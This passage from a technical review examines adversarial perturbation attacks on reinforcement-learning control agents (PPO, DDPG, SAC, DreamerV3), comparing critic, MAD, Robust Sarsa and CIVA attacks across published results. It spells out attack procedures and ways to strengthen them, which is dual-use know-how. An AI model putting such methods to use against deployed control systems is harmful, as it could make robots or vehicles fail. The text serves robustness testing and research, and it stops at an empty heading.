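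These budgets can also be far from the error of a real sensor. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its sensor is accurate to 0.001 radians. The sensor error is then 0.005 standard deviations, a tenth of the Walker2d budget. A tester who knows each sensor's error can divide it by the standard deviation of the corresponding input to get a separate ε for that input.

A fixed budget is also the same at every moment of an episode. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this makes attacks too strong in some states and too weak in others. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain it can recover even if it loses nearly all the information in its observation, but on the bridge the same perturbation makes the task impossible. They are concerned with training, where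 an agent learns nothing from an impossible task. By the same argument, a few critical moments may account for most of the return lost in a test.

### Using the critic to find a harmful action

DDPG and SAC train a critic Q(s, a), which an attacker can use to identify bad actions. In the critic attack, the attacker searches for a perturbed state ŝ that makes the policy choose an action with a low value in the true state s₀.

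1. Set ŝ to s₀.
2. Compute π(ŝ), the action that the victim would choose, and its value in the true state, Q(s₀, π(ŝ)).
3. Propagate the gradient of this value back through the critic's action input and the actor to ŝ.
4. Move every input of ŝ by a step η in the direction that lowers the value, and clip it to within ε of s₀.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times, then give ŝ to the victim.

Pattanaik and colleagues introduced the attack with a different gradient. They differentiated Q(s, π(s)), so the state changed in both places:

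∇ₛ Q(s, π(s)) = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂s)

The first term describes how the value would change if the robot were actually in another state. An attacker who only alters the observation cannot bring that about. Zhang and colleagues therefore hold the critic's state input at s₀, leaving only the second term, and found this version more successful.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a robot's state is its speed x₁ and tilt x₂, and the true state is (0, 0). The critic is Q(s, a) = 10x₁ − (a − x₂)², so the best action equals the tilt. The policy outputs x₂ + 0.1, which is slightly too high and doesn't depend on the speed.

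The gradient of Q(s, π(s)) is (10, 0), so the original attack lowers the reported speed, which leaves the action the same. Pattanaik and colleagues try many step lengths along this direction and keep the most harmful, but here none changes the action. The corrected gradient is (0, −0.2), so the attack raises the reported tilt. With ε = 0.1, the action moves from 0.1 to 0.2 and its value falls from −0.01 to −0.04.

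The corrected gradient can also fail. If the policy chose exactly the best action, ∂Q/∂a would be zero at s₀, and so would the whole gradient. DDPG trains its actor to choose that action. In practice the actor is usually slightly off, and a step based on the gradient's sign works even when the gradient is tiny, but starting from a random point near s₀ is safer.

The attack depends on the quality of the critic. If the critic has learned poorly, or its estimate changes erratically with the action, it gives a misleading direction, and the policy looks more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues also object that the critic is used in training but not when the policy runs. Two identical policies with different critics could therefore get different robustness scores.

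PPO and TRPO learn V(s) rather than Q(s, a), so they lack the critic this attack needs. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues instead use an attack that lowers V(ŝ), with the flawed loss described earlier for discrete actions. The "critic" results for PPO in their tables come from this substitute, so they do not test the attack on Q.

### Maximising the change in the action

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs only the policy. Its motivation is Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost value. In full, for a policy π with value V, and value Ṽ under the worst adversary, the bound is

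max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

D_TV is the total variation distance between the action distributions. The proof treats the attacked victim as a second policy that samples its actions from π(· | ν(s)). It then applies an existing bound on the difference between two policies' values when their action distributions are close.

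MAD maximises only an upper bound on the loss, so a large change in the distribution allows a large loss but does not guarantee one.

Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the KL divergence, which limits it from above: D_TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2). For PPO's Gaussian policy, with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state, the KL divergence is

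D_KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

This is half the squared distance between the two mean actions, with more weight on motors that have less random variation. The Bhattacharyya distance that Duan and colleagues use is exactly a quarter of it in this case, for perturbations of any size.

Suppose a policy controls one motor, its mean action is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and an attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.075. Raising x₁ and x₃ and lowering x₂, each by 0.075, raises the mean action by 0.075 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.2625, the largest possible shift. Reversing all three changes lowers it by the same amount.

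The size of this shift relative to the policy's own randomness depends on the standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.1, the shift is 2.6 standard deviations and the total variation distance is 0.81, so the distributions overlap little. If σ is 1, the shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation and the distance is 0.10. The attack may still do harm even then, because random variation partly cancels out over many steps, whereas an attacker can push in the same direction every time. If the tester always uses the policy's mean action, the action moves by 0.2625 whatever σ is.

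DDPG's policy is deterministic, so any change in its action gives a total variation distance of 1 and makes the bound useless. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise to the action, which makes the distance roughly proportional to the shift in the action divided by σ. Their formula, √(2/π) times that ratio, is twice the usual total variation distance because they omit a factor of one half in the derivation. For the attack, they set Σ to the identity matrix and maximise the squared Euclidean distance between the two actions.

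### Why MAD cannot start from the true state

As with discrete actions, the KL divergence has a zero gradient at the true state. In the example, if δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the changes to the inputs, the squared shift is (2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃)² and its gradient is

2(2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃) · (2, −1, 0.5)

When all three changes are zero, FGSM returns the state unchanged, and so does PGD after any number of steps. A tester who overlooked this would conclude that the policy is perfectly robust.

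Almost any small random start solves the problem. If the start makes the bracket positive, the following steps raise the action to the full 0.2625, and if negative, they lower it by as much. The direction of the attack is therefore random, even though pushing a motor one way may be harmless and the other way may make the robot fall.

Zhang and colleagues start at the true state but add random noise to every gradient, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. One step is

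g = ∇L(ŝ) + √(2 / (βη)) ξ,  ŝ ← ŝ − η sign(g)

where L is the negative KL divergence, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and β is an inverse temperature. The first step moves every input in a random direction because the gradient is zero, and later steps combine the gradient with the noise. After each step, the attacker clips the state to the allowed range.

The value of β is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of search in their robust training and report a "temperature parameter" β of 10⁻⁵. If this value is used as the inverse temperature in the formula above, with a step size of 0.0075, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5,000, which would probably drown out the gradient. The reported value makes more sense as a temperature. A few lines of code are enough to check for this problem by comparing the size of the noise with that of the gradient.

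MAD finds one perturbation and so gives a lower bound on how far the action can move. Convex relaxation, which replaces a network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds, gives an upper bound. For vanilla DDPG agents, this upper bound is too loose to be useful. In Hopper, the relaxation gave each motor command a range of possible values that averaged 1.45, out of a full range of 2.

### Robust Sarsa

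The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack gives the attacker a critic even if the victim never had one. The victim's weights are fixed, so the attacker can run it, record what happens and fit a new network Q(s, a) to the results. Sarsa is an older learning algorithm named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. For N recorded steps, Zhang and colleagues minimise

Σᵢ [rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]² + λ Σᵢ max over â in B(aᵢ) of [Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)]²

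The first sum is the temporal-difference loss, which trains the critic to make successive estimates consistent with the rewards. If a step earns 5 points and the critic values the next state and action at 300, then with γ = 0.99 the value of the current state and action should be 5 + 297 = 302. An estimate of 310 is 8 too high and adds 8² = 64 to the loss.

The second sum penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. The set B(aᵢ) contains actions close to the recorded one, for instance all actions within 0.05 of it on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate varies by up to 3 within that set, the step adds 9λ to the loss.

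The penalty is necessary because the recorded data contain only actions that the victim chose. Between and around those actions, the fitted network may have steep slopes that do not correspond to any real difference in return. A gradient attack would follow those slopes to an action that the critic gives a very low value but that is harmless to the robot.

Too strong a penalty also does harm because it flattens real differences between actions along with false ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit critics with several values of λ and report the lowest return. They also widen B(aᵢ) gradually during training and use convex relaxation to put an upper bound on the maximum in the second sum. After training, the attack follows the same five steps as the critic attack.

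RS needs more access than MAD because the attacker must run the victim in the environment or a good simulator and observe the rewards. It is still a per-step attack, and its fitted values don't reflect the attacker's later perturbations, just as a DQN's values don't.

### Results on vanilla PPO agents

In both studies, Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on vanilla PPO agents and averaged each return over fifty episodes. The critic column shows returns under the substitute attack that lowers V(ŝ).

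| Year | Environment | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| 2020 | Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| 2020 | Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| 2021 | Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 |
| 2021 | Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 |
| 2021 | Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 |
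| 2021 | HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 |

RS lowered the return most in all seven rows. In the 2020 Walker2d test, it cut the return by 80 per cent, while MAD cut it by 3 per cent, about the same as random noise. MAD was also hardly better than noise on the 2021 Walker2d agent. A tester who ran only MAD, the V-based attack and random noise on the 2020 agent would have reported that the policy was robust.

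The Walker2d results show that a large change in the action is not necessarily harmful. To see how this can happen, we can add a second motor to the earlier example, with mean action 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂. We assume that the value of the state falls by 40 for each unit increase in the second motor's command and does not depend on the first motor.

MAD mainly changes the first motor's command, which is easier to move. It shifts that command by 0.2625 and the second motor's by only 0.03, and the direction is random, so the value either falls or rises by 1.2. An attack that follows the critic raises x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₃ unchanged, which raises the second motor's command by 0.09 and lowers the value by 3.6. This is three times the drop that MAD causes at best, with less than half as large a change in the overall action.

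Some of the changes MAD causes in the policy's output may also have no effect because of motor limits. A Gaussian policy can output a mean beyond the strongest command that the simulator accepts, and the simulator then clips the command to the limit. A shift in the mean from 1.5 to 2.5 is large by MAD's measure but has no effect on a motor with a limit of 1. Measuring the change in the clipped command would show whether this happens often.

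In Humanoid, the return rose from 5,271 to 5,495 under the V-based attack, probably by chance, since the clean returns had a standard deviation of 1,074. MAD was almost as effective as RS there, so it can find harmful directions in some tasks without information about value.

The smoothness penalty strengthened the Sarsa attack in two of the three environments from 2020. Without it, the attack reduced the return only to 2,757 in Hopper and 2,225 in Walker2d, compared with 779 and 914 with it. In Humanoid, the attack worked better without the penalty and reduced the return to 716. The lowest Humanoid return in the study's main results was 884, from a combination of RS and MAD, so those results slightly understate how fragile the Humanoid agent was.

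Some details make exact replication difficult. The main results list Hopper's budget as 0.075, but the comparison with and without the penalty lists it as 0.05 for the same RS returns. The clean Hopper result and its standard deviation are practically identical in the 2020 and 2021 studies, which suggests that both used the same agent. Random noise nevertheless lowered the agent's return to 2,915 in one study and 2,101 in the other, so the noise may have been different.

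The 2021 study trained 21 agents for each task and chose the one with median robustness, which makes its results less dependent on a lucky training run. It also tested an attack that needs no access to the victim's weights, in which the attacker trains an imitator on 100 episodes of the victim's behaviour and runs MAD on the imitator. This lowered the return slightly more than MAD on the victim did in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, to 2,786 and 1,637. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning lowered the return further than any of these attacks in all four environments, so none of them reached the worst case.

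### Results on DDPG agents

DDPG has a real Q-critic, so the critic attack applies in its intended form. Zhang and colleagues trained 11 vanilla agents per task in 2020 and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack:

| Environment | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | RS and MAD combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 | 142 |
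| Hopper | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 2,056 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 | −27.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 | 790 |

No attack was strongest in every environment. The critic attack and MAD did more damage than RS in Ant and Reacher, but they were weak in Hopper, where RS cut the return by 82 per cent.

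InvertedPendulum is the clearest case of a false impression of robustness. Four of the five attacks left the agent with a perfect score in every episode, but under the fifth, RS, it dropped the pole after about 92 steps. RS without its smoothness penalty also had no effect.

MAD may fail in InvertedPendulum because it pushes in a random direction. The cart has only one motor, so MAD can only push its command up or down, and the direction is random at each time step. Opposite pushes would largely cancel, and the pole would stay up. RS uses a value estimate to keep pushing in the harmful direction. A tester could check this by making MAD push the command up throughout one episode and down throughout another.

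The combined attack minimises a weighted sum of the RS and MAD losses. With all the weight on the RS loss, it is the same as RS, so a full search over weights could not have done worse than RS alone. In Hopper and InvertedPendulum, the agent's returns were much higher under the combined attack than under RS, which means that the search missed good weights. Zhang and colleagues tried several weights, but the best one depends on the scale of the rewards.

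The vanilla DDPG agents often walked poorly even without an attack. Their return in Ant was about a quarter of the PPO agent's, and their return in Walker2d had a standard deviation of 1,418 around a mean of 1,870. The percentage of return lost to an attack is therefore less informative for these agents than for the PPO agents.

### Sampled actions in attacks on TRPO

Even the strongest attack lowered the TRPO agents' return by only 21 to 41 per cent in the three driving tasks of Duan and colleagues, with a budget of 0.1. These losses are moderate compared with those on MuJoCo walkers, although the tasks and budgets differ too much for a direct comparison.

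Ordinary PGD had surprisingly little effect in this study. In the goal task, 50 steps of PGD reduced the return from 26.0 to 24.6, while a single step of FGSM reduced it to 23.1. FGSM was also more effective than 50-step PGD in the other two tasks.

The loss probably explains this. In Duan and colleagues' description of PGD, each step samples one action from the clean policy and one from the perturbed policy, and increases the squared difference between them. Much of that difference is random. In the one-motor example with σ = 1, the difference between two sampled actions has a standard deviation of 1.41, but the attack can shift the mean by at most 0.2625. Even after the full shift, the next step would go in the right direction only 57 per cent of the time.

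PGD then moves back and forth instead of steadily outwards. With the study's step size of 2/255, a random walk typically ends about 0.055 from its starting point after 50 steps, just over half the budget, and about 0.078 after 100. FGSM always moves the full distance in one step, even if the direction is random. PGD did do better with 100 steps than with 50 in all three tasks. An attacker can avoid the problem by comparing mean actions or whole distributions instead of samples.

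### PPO and SAC under the same attacks

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) tested vanilla PPO and SAC agents with the usual budgets for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The critic attack lowers V for PPO and Q for SAC. Each return is an average over twenty episodes.

| Environment | Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS |
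|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | 3,447 | 3,821 | 4,448 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | 3,424 | 3,288 | 4,215 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,018 | 3,122 | 3,569 | 2,463 | 1,360 |
| Hopper | SAC | 3,199 | 3,213 | 3,281 | 3,194 | 3,337 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,895 | 3,953 | 3,847 | 3,921 | 2,140 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 5,866 | 5,601 | 3,550 | 4,288 | 2,732 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,628 | 5,586 | 3,813 | 2,968 | 1,975 |
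| Ant | SAC | 6,583 | 996 | −23 | −27 | −106 |

Neither algorithm is more robust in general. The SAC agent lost nothing in Hopper, where the PPO agent lost more than half of its return under RS. In Ant, the PPO agent kept about a third of its return and the SAC agent kept none. In HalfCheetah, both agents ended up with returns of about 3,300 to 3,400 under the strongest attack, but the SAC agent had started with nearly twice as much.

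The comparison is not entirely fair to either algorithm. Nakanishi and colleagues used recurrent PPO agents, which keep a memory of earlier observations, where the available code provided them. This may also help explain why RS was weaker than the other two gradient attacks on PPO in HalfCheetah, although it had been by far the strongest in 2021. That year, Zhang and colleagues found that a recurrent PPO agent for HalfCheetah kept a return of 2,899 under RS, compared with 489 for the ordinary agent. The effort put into the attack also matters, since the 2021 study fitted 30 critics for each victim and reported the most damaging one.

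Some of the averages combine two kinds of episode. Under RS, the SAC agent in Walker2d had a mean return of 2,732 with a standard deviation of 2,710, which suggests that it fell early in some episodes and walked almost normally in others. With twenty episodes, the standard error of the mean is about 600, so the gap of 818 between RS and the critic attack may be due to chance. The median and the share of episodes that end in a fall would describe such an agent better than the mean.

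Random noise alone removed 85 per cent of the SAC agent's return in Ant. That left little for the gradient attacks to remove, so their results at this budget do not show whether the agent has particularly sensitive directions. Testing for them requires an ε small enough that the agent still walks well under noise.

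## Explaining why some agents and environments lose more than others

The return an agent loses depends on how much the perturbations change its actions and how much those changes reduce the reward in its environment. Suppose a walker earns one point per time step for up to 1,000 steps, and an attack gives it a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step. If a fall ends the episode, the average return is about 100, a loss of about 90 per cent. If the walker can get up again after 50 steps, it walks about two thirds of the time and earns about 667, a loss of about 33 per cent, even though the policy is equally sensitive in both cases.

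Most proposed explanations concern the policy rather than the environment. Researchers have tested only some of them, and the algorithms they compare usually differ in several ways.

### The 2017 ranking of DQN as most fragile

Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that DQN agents lost most, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but they tested only one to three policies for each game and algorithm. If the algorithm made no difference, three DQN policies would all lose more than three A3C policies in about one comparison in 20. With only one A3C policy, as in Seaquest, this would happen in one comparison in four. The same result in three games is probably not chance, but Seaquest adds little evidence to the comparison with A3C.

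Each algorithm also had a separate implementation. The TRPO code came from the software library that Huang and colleagues used, while the DQN and A3C code came from elsewhere. A quirk in the DQN code would affect every game, so consistent results across games cannot rule out the code as a cause of the differences between algorithms.

The attack's loss also differed between the agents, because only DQN needed an added softmax. A poorly chosen temperature for that softmax may have made DQN look more robust than it was. Saturation in A3C's softmax would instead have exaggerated DQN's disadvantage.

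The ranking is reasonable evidence about those particular agents under small single-step attacks. It is weak evidence that Q-learning itself makes a policy fragile.

### Deterministic and stochastic policies

Unlike DQN agents, A3C and TRPO agents can sample their actions, which can help or hurt them under attack. Suppose there are two actions and a perturbation lowers the probability of the better one from 60 to 40 per cent. An agent that always takes the most probable action now always chooses the worse one, while a sampling agent chooses it 60 per cent of the time, up from 40. If the probability falls from 98 to 60 per cent, the agent that takes the most probable action still chooses the better one, but the sampling agent's error rate rises from 2 to 40 per cent.

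Oikarinen and colleagues attacked DQN and A3C agents with the same PGD attack and made both agents always take their top action rather than sampling one. The A3C agent still did much better, so sampling cannot explain the difference in that test. The test also does not show that the training algorithm was responsible, because the two networks differed in other ways, including their use of max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. Running one trained agent with and without sampling would isolate the effect of sampling.

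SAC goes further than A3C and rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that this explains why SAC agents tend to be robust in Hopper and Walker2d. They cite a proof that such training protects against changes in the rewards and dynamics, and argue that perturbed observations look like changed dynamics to the agent. Their results for vanilla SAC support this suggestion only in Hopper, where the agent kept a return of at least 2,979 under every attack. In Walker2d, a trained adversary cut the return from 5,866 to 337.

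### Gaps between Q-values

When an agent has time to correct a wrong move, the best action is only slightly better than the alternative, so their Q-values are close together. A3C's policy can still give the best action a probability of 98 per cent. This could make a DQN agent's choice easier to change than an A3C agent's.

The size of the gap matters only in relation to how quickly the Q-values change with the input. For an ℓ∞ budget, the earlier linear estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes the action becomes

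ε* = G / ‖h‖₁

where G is the gap between the two highest Q-values and h is the gradient of their difference. Rescaling the Q-values leaves ε* the same. For an A3C agent, the softmax inputs can replace the Q-values, so a tester can compare typical values of ε* for both agents on the same frames. Huang and colleagues reported returns and not these distances. Small gaps are therefore consistent with their ranking, but their study did not test this explanation.

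Small gaps between action values can explain why a DQN agent's actions change easily, but they explain large losses of return less well. Each such change should do little harm, so a large loss requires many small mistakes to add up.

### Reward-based training and misleading gradients

An agent can seem robust because its gradients mislead the attacker. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, found a clear case of this in image classifiers. They trained some networks on labels in the usual way and others with a policy-gradient method that rewarded each correct guess. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, PGD reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 5 per cent and the reward-trained classifier's to 56 per cent.

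Most of that advantage disappeared under other attacks. A stronger version of PGD left the ordinary classifier with 15 per cent accuracy and the reward-trained one with 17 per cent. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced both to about 12 per cent. Perturbations computed on the ordinary classifier reduced the reward-trained one to 8 per cent. The reward-trained network had smaller gradients, and their direction kept changing between PGD steps, so PGD often missed harmful perturbations.

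These networks each made one prediction per image, so none was a control policy. The reward-trained networks also trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 100, which may account for part of the difference. The study compares learning from rewards with learning from labels, but DQN and A3C both learn from rewards.

The 2017 results are evidence against the same explanation, misleading gradients, for A3C. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did less harm than perturbations computed on the victim itself. If A3C's gradients had been as misleading as those of the reward-trained classifier, the perturbations from the other policy should have done more harm than A3C's own.

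### Smoothness of the policy

A smooth policy changes its action distribution only slightly when its input changes slightly. Formally, a policy is L-Lipschitz if, for any two states s and s′,

D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | s′)) ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

If a policy's action distribution changes by at most L per unit change in its input, an attacker with a budget of ε can shift the distribution by at most Lε. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses this property to bound how much an attacker can raise the cost of safety violations. The bound is smaller when L or ε is smaller, and it also depends on how far the policy stays from unsafe states. Because it is only an upper bound, a policy with a large L may still lose little.

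Adding randomness to a policy's actions makes it smoother by this definition. In the earlier one-motor example, the mean action was 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, so an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move the mean by up to 3.5ε. L is then about 1.4 if the action's standard deviation is 1, and about 14 if it is 0.1. The effects of smoothness and sampling are therefore hard to separate in stochastic policies.

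Smoothness has the best experimental support of these explanations, because researchers have changed it while keeping the algorithm the same. Nakanishi and colleagues trained PPO and SAC agents with and without a penalty for changes in the action distribution under perturbation. The table shows each agent's lowest average return under any attack they ran, including adversaries trained by reinforcement learning.

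| Environment | PPO | PPO with penalty | SAC | SAC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −128 | 2,839 | −51 | 2,026 |
| Hopper | 871 | 1,528 | 2,979 | 2,947 |
| Walker2d | 540 | 281 | 337 | 5,180 |
| Ant | −404 | 3,196 | −1,953 | 68 |

The penalty raised the lowest return in six of the eight comparisons. It also made the SAC agent in Ant far less sensitive to random noise, raising its return under noise from 996 to 6,117. The clearest exception is PPO in Walker2d, where two trained adversaries reduced the smoother agent's return to below 300, although every other attack left it above 3,900.

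Penalizing a policy for not being smooth can make it perform worse when it isn't under attack. In HalfCheetah, the penalty lowered the SAC agent's return without an attack from 10,985 to 6,350. For discrete actions, *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) instead limits the Lipschitz constant L through the design of the policy network.

The choice of attack can also distort a comparison between algorithms. In the same study, Nakanishi and colleagues found SAC agents more sensitive than PPO agents to the critic attack. They attribute this to SAC's explicit Q-function, which gives the attacker better information about which actions are harmful than the V function used to attack PPO. Fitting a Q-critic to the PPO agent, as in Robust Sarsa, would remove part of this difference.

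### Memory and the attack on DreamerV3

Memory could protect an agent because earlier observations can reveal that the current one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best response to an adversary may depend on the history of observations, since one perturbed observation no longer identifies the true state. An agent trained without an adversary has no particular reason to learn to use its memory this way, yet in their HalfCheetah tests the recurrent PPO agent did much better than the feedforward one under the Robust Sarsa (RS) attack.

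DreamerV3's results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues argue that its recurrent memory dilutes perturbations that change from frame to frame, and they designed CIVA to perturb inputs in more consistent directions.

1. The attacker lets the victim play normally and, after 200 steps, computes perturbations for 600 frames. Each comes from eight PGD steps that lower the critic's value estimate.
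2. Each perturbation consists of 12,288 numbers, one for every colour value in a 64 by 64 image. The attacker stacks them as the rows of a matrix.
3. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the directions that the perturbations have most in common. The attacker keeps the first 32, which account for over 95 per cent of the perturbations' total squared size.
4. During the attack, PGD searches only for the best combination of these 32 directions, again by lowering the value estimate.
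5. The attacker smooths the result by combining three quarters of the previous frame's coefficients with one quarter of the new ones. The attacker then converts them back to pixels and clips them to the budget.

Wang and colleagues compared CIVA with five other attacks at a budget of 24/255. The universal perturbation adds one fixed pattern to every frame, PA-AD uses a trained adversary, and Illusory is also designed to keep the frames plausible. Crafter is a survival game that rewards the agent for unlocking achievements.

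| Attack | Walking | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| MAD | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 19 | 9.1 |
| Universal perturbation | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | 795 | 16 | 8.1 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |

On the walking task, MAD cut the return by 1.84 per cent, the universal perturbation by 23.25 per cent and CIVA by 26.07 per cent. All the attacks began at step 200 of 1,000, so the agent had probably already earned about a fifth of its normal return, and CIVA removed roughly a third of the rest.

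CIVA's shared directions matter more than its smoothing. Without smoothing, CIVA did slightly more damage on the walking task, cutting the return by 26.84 per cent. With 32 random directions instead of the selected ones, it cut the return by only 6.90 per cent. Searching all 12,288 dimensions without smoothing cut it by 12.61 per cent. These results fit the idea that consistent perturbations build up in the agent's memory, but eight PGD steps may also work better in 32 dimensions than in 12,288. Running the full search with many more steps would help separate these explanations.

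MAD performed poorly on the walking task, but it did alter the frames, and it changed the action distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.753. Code that followed the published listings in exact arithmetic would have returned every frame unchanged, because MAD and DAPGD both start from zero perturbation, where the gradients of their losses vanish. Rounding errors may have provided the first step, because taking the sign of a tiny gradient turns it into a full-sized step. DreamerV3's internal summary also includes random samples, so two passes over the same frame can give different action distributions and a nonzero gradient.

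The zero start therefore did not disable MAD, though its first direction may have been random. MAD and DAPGD have similar losses and changed the action distribution by almost the same amount on the walking task, yet DAPGD cut the return by 18.79 per cent. In Pong, MAD did far more damage than DAPGD. Such large reversals are more likely to come from chance or details of the code than from the difference between the losses.

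The five episodes reported for each result may also not all be independent. All six attacked Pong averages are whole numbers, but the average of five whole-number scores is whole only about one time in five. All the Crafter averages end in exactly 0.1. The five episodes may have been identical, in which case the table effectively compares single episodes.

The results are weak evidence that memory protects DreamerV3, because the study attacked only DreamerV3 agents and included no similar agent without memory for comparison. It also did not test random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from the gradients.

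### How forgiving the environment is

The DreamerV3 walking task lasts 1,000 steps even if the body falls, whereas an episode of MuJoCo's Walker2d ends with a fall. This difference in rules may partly explain why the loss was 26 per cent under CIVA but 80 per cent for a PPO agent under RS. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that one changed action early in an episode can derail the rest.

An agent can lose most of its return even when episodes don't end early, as in HalfCheetah. Oikarinen and colleagues describe that environment as naturally robust, but the 2021 PPO agent lost 93 per cent of its return there under RS. An agent that stops moving forwards earns almost nothing, even if it stays upright. In a grid-world example from Zhang and colleagues, reporting the agent's position as a neighbouring square keeps it from ever reaching its goal.

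*RoAd-RL* tested DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander and in a highway simulator, which has 25 inputs that describe the movement of nearby cars. For each algorithm and environment, the study trained one agent and ran 120 episodes at each of five budgets: 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. It summarised the returns R(ε) in a normalised area under the curve:

normalised area = ∫ R_attacked(ε) dε / ∫ R_clean(ε) dε

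Both integrals run from 0 to 0.05. A score of 1 means the attack made no difference on average, and lower scores mean a loss of return.

| Environment | Algorithm | FGSM | PGD | Few inputs (JSMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
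| Highway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

Very different curves can produce the same score. If straight lines connect the five points, the two largest budgets carry 65 per cent of the weight in the score. An agent could score 0.793 by losing 22 per cent of its return at every budget above zero, or by losing nothing up to 0.025 and 83 per cent at 0.05.

PPO's scores above 1 on LunarLander do not mean that it was robust. *RoAd-RL* describes this agent as close to random play, so small perturbations sometimes helped it by chance. Dividing by a clean return near zero exaggerates the effect. If the agent normally earns 10 points, gaining 4 more gives a score of 1.4. The agent's best average in training was 122.5, but its clean return in the tests was probably much lower, because one defense gave it a score of −16.6. With a clean return of 122.5, that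 score would mean an average return of about −2,030.

PGD did less harm than FGSM to the DQN agent, perhaps because its default step size of ε/K left part of the budget unused wherever a gradient changed sign. The optional random start in the *RoAd-RL* package can make this worse. An input that starts 0.6ε below its true value and moves up in all ten steps ends only 0.4ε above it. Even if no gradient changes sign, inputs that start at random end an average of only 0.75ε from their true values. Repeating the test with steps of 0.25ε would show whether the step size was responsible.

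SAC had the lowest LunarLander score, but it was tested on a version with continuous controls and under a different norm. *RoAd-RL* uses ℓ∞ budgets for discrete actions and ℓ2 budgets for continuous ones. Moving all eight LunarLander inputs by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.141, nearly three times the largest ℓ2 budget. Attacks on the SAC agent were therefore more tightly limited than those on the DQN agent, yet SAC lost more under PGD. The algorithms still can't be ranked fairly because the agents used different controls.

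The highway agents may have withstood the attacks for reasons other than a forgiving environment. The PPO agent scored 1.000 under every attack, with and without each of the six defenses. An agent that ignores its observations and always takes the same action would produce this result. The SAC agent did respond to its observations, since averaging the last three of them cut its score to about 0.54. The attacks may have failed because the perturbations were too small. An ℓ2 budget of 0.05 spread evenly over 25 inputs changes each by only 0.01.

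A tester can measure how much mistakes matter in an environment by replacing a fixed share of the agent's actions with random ones and leaving the observations unchanged. If the return stays high, those mistakes do little harm there. If the return drops sharply but the agent does well under attack, the attack is probably changing few of the actions that matter.

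## Perturbation directions shared across states, games and training methods

A per-step attack computes a new perturbation for every frame, but this may be unnecessary. Kos and Song reused one perturbation for nine more frames without making the attack less effective, and Wang and colleagues found that 32 directions captured nearly all of their perturbations of DreamerV3's frames. If a single direction can fool a policy in every state, the attacker only needs to compute gradients once, before the game begins.

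### High-sensitivity directions

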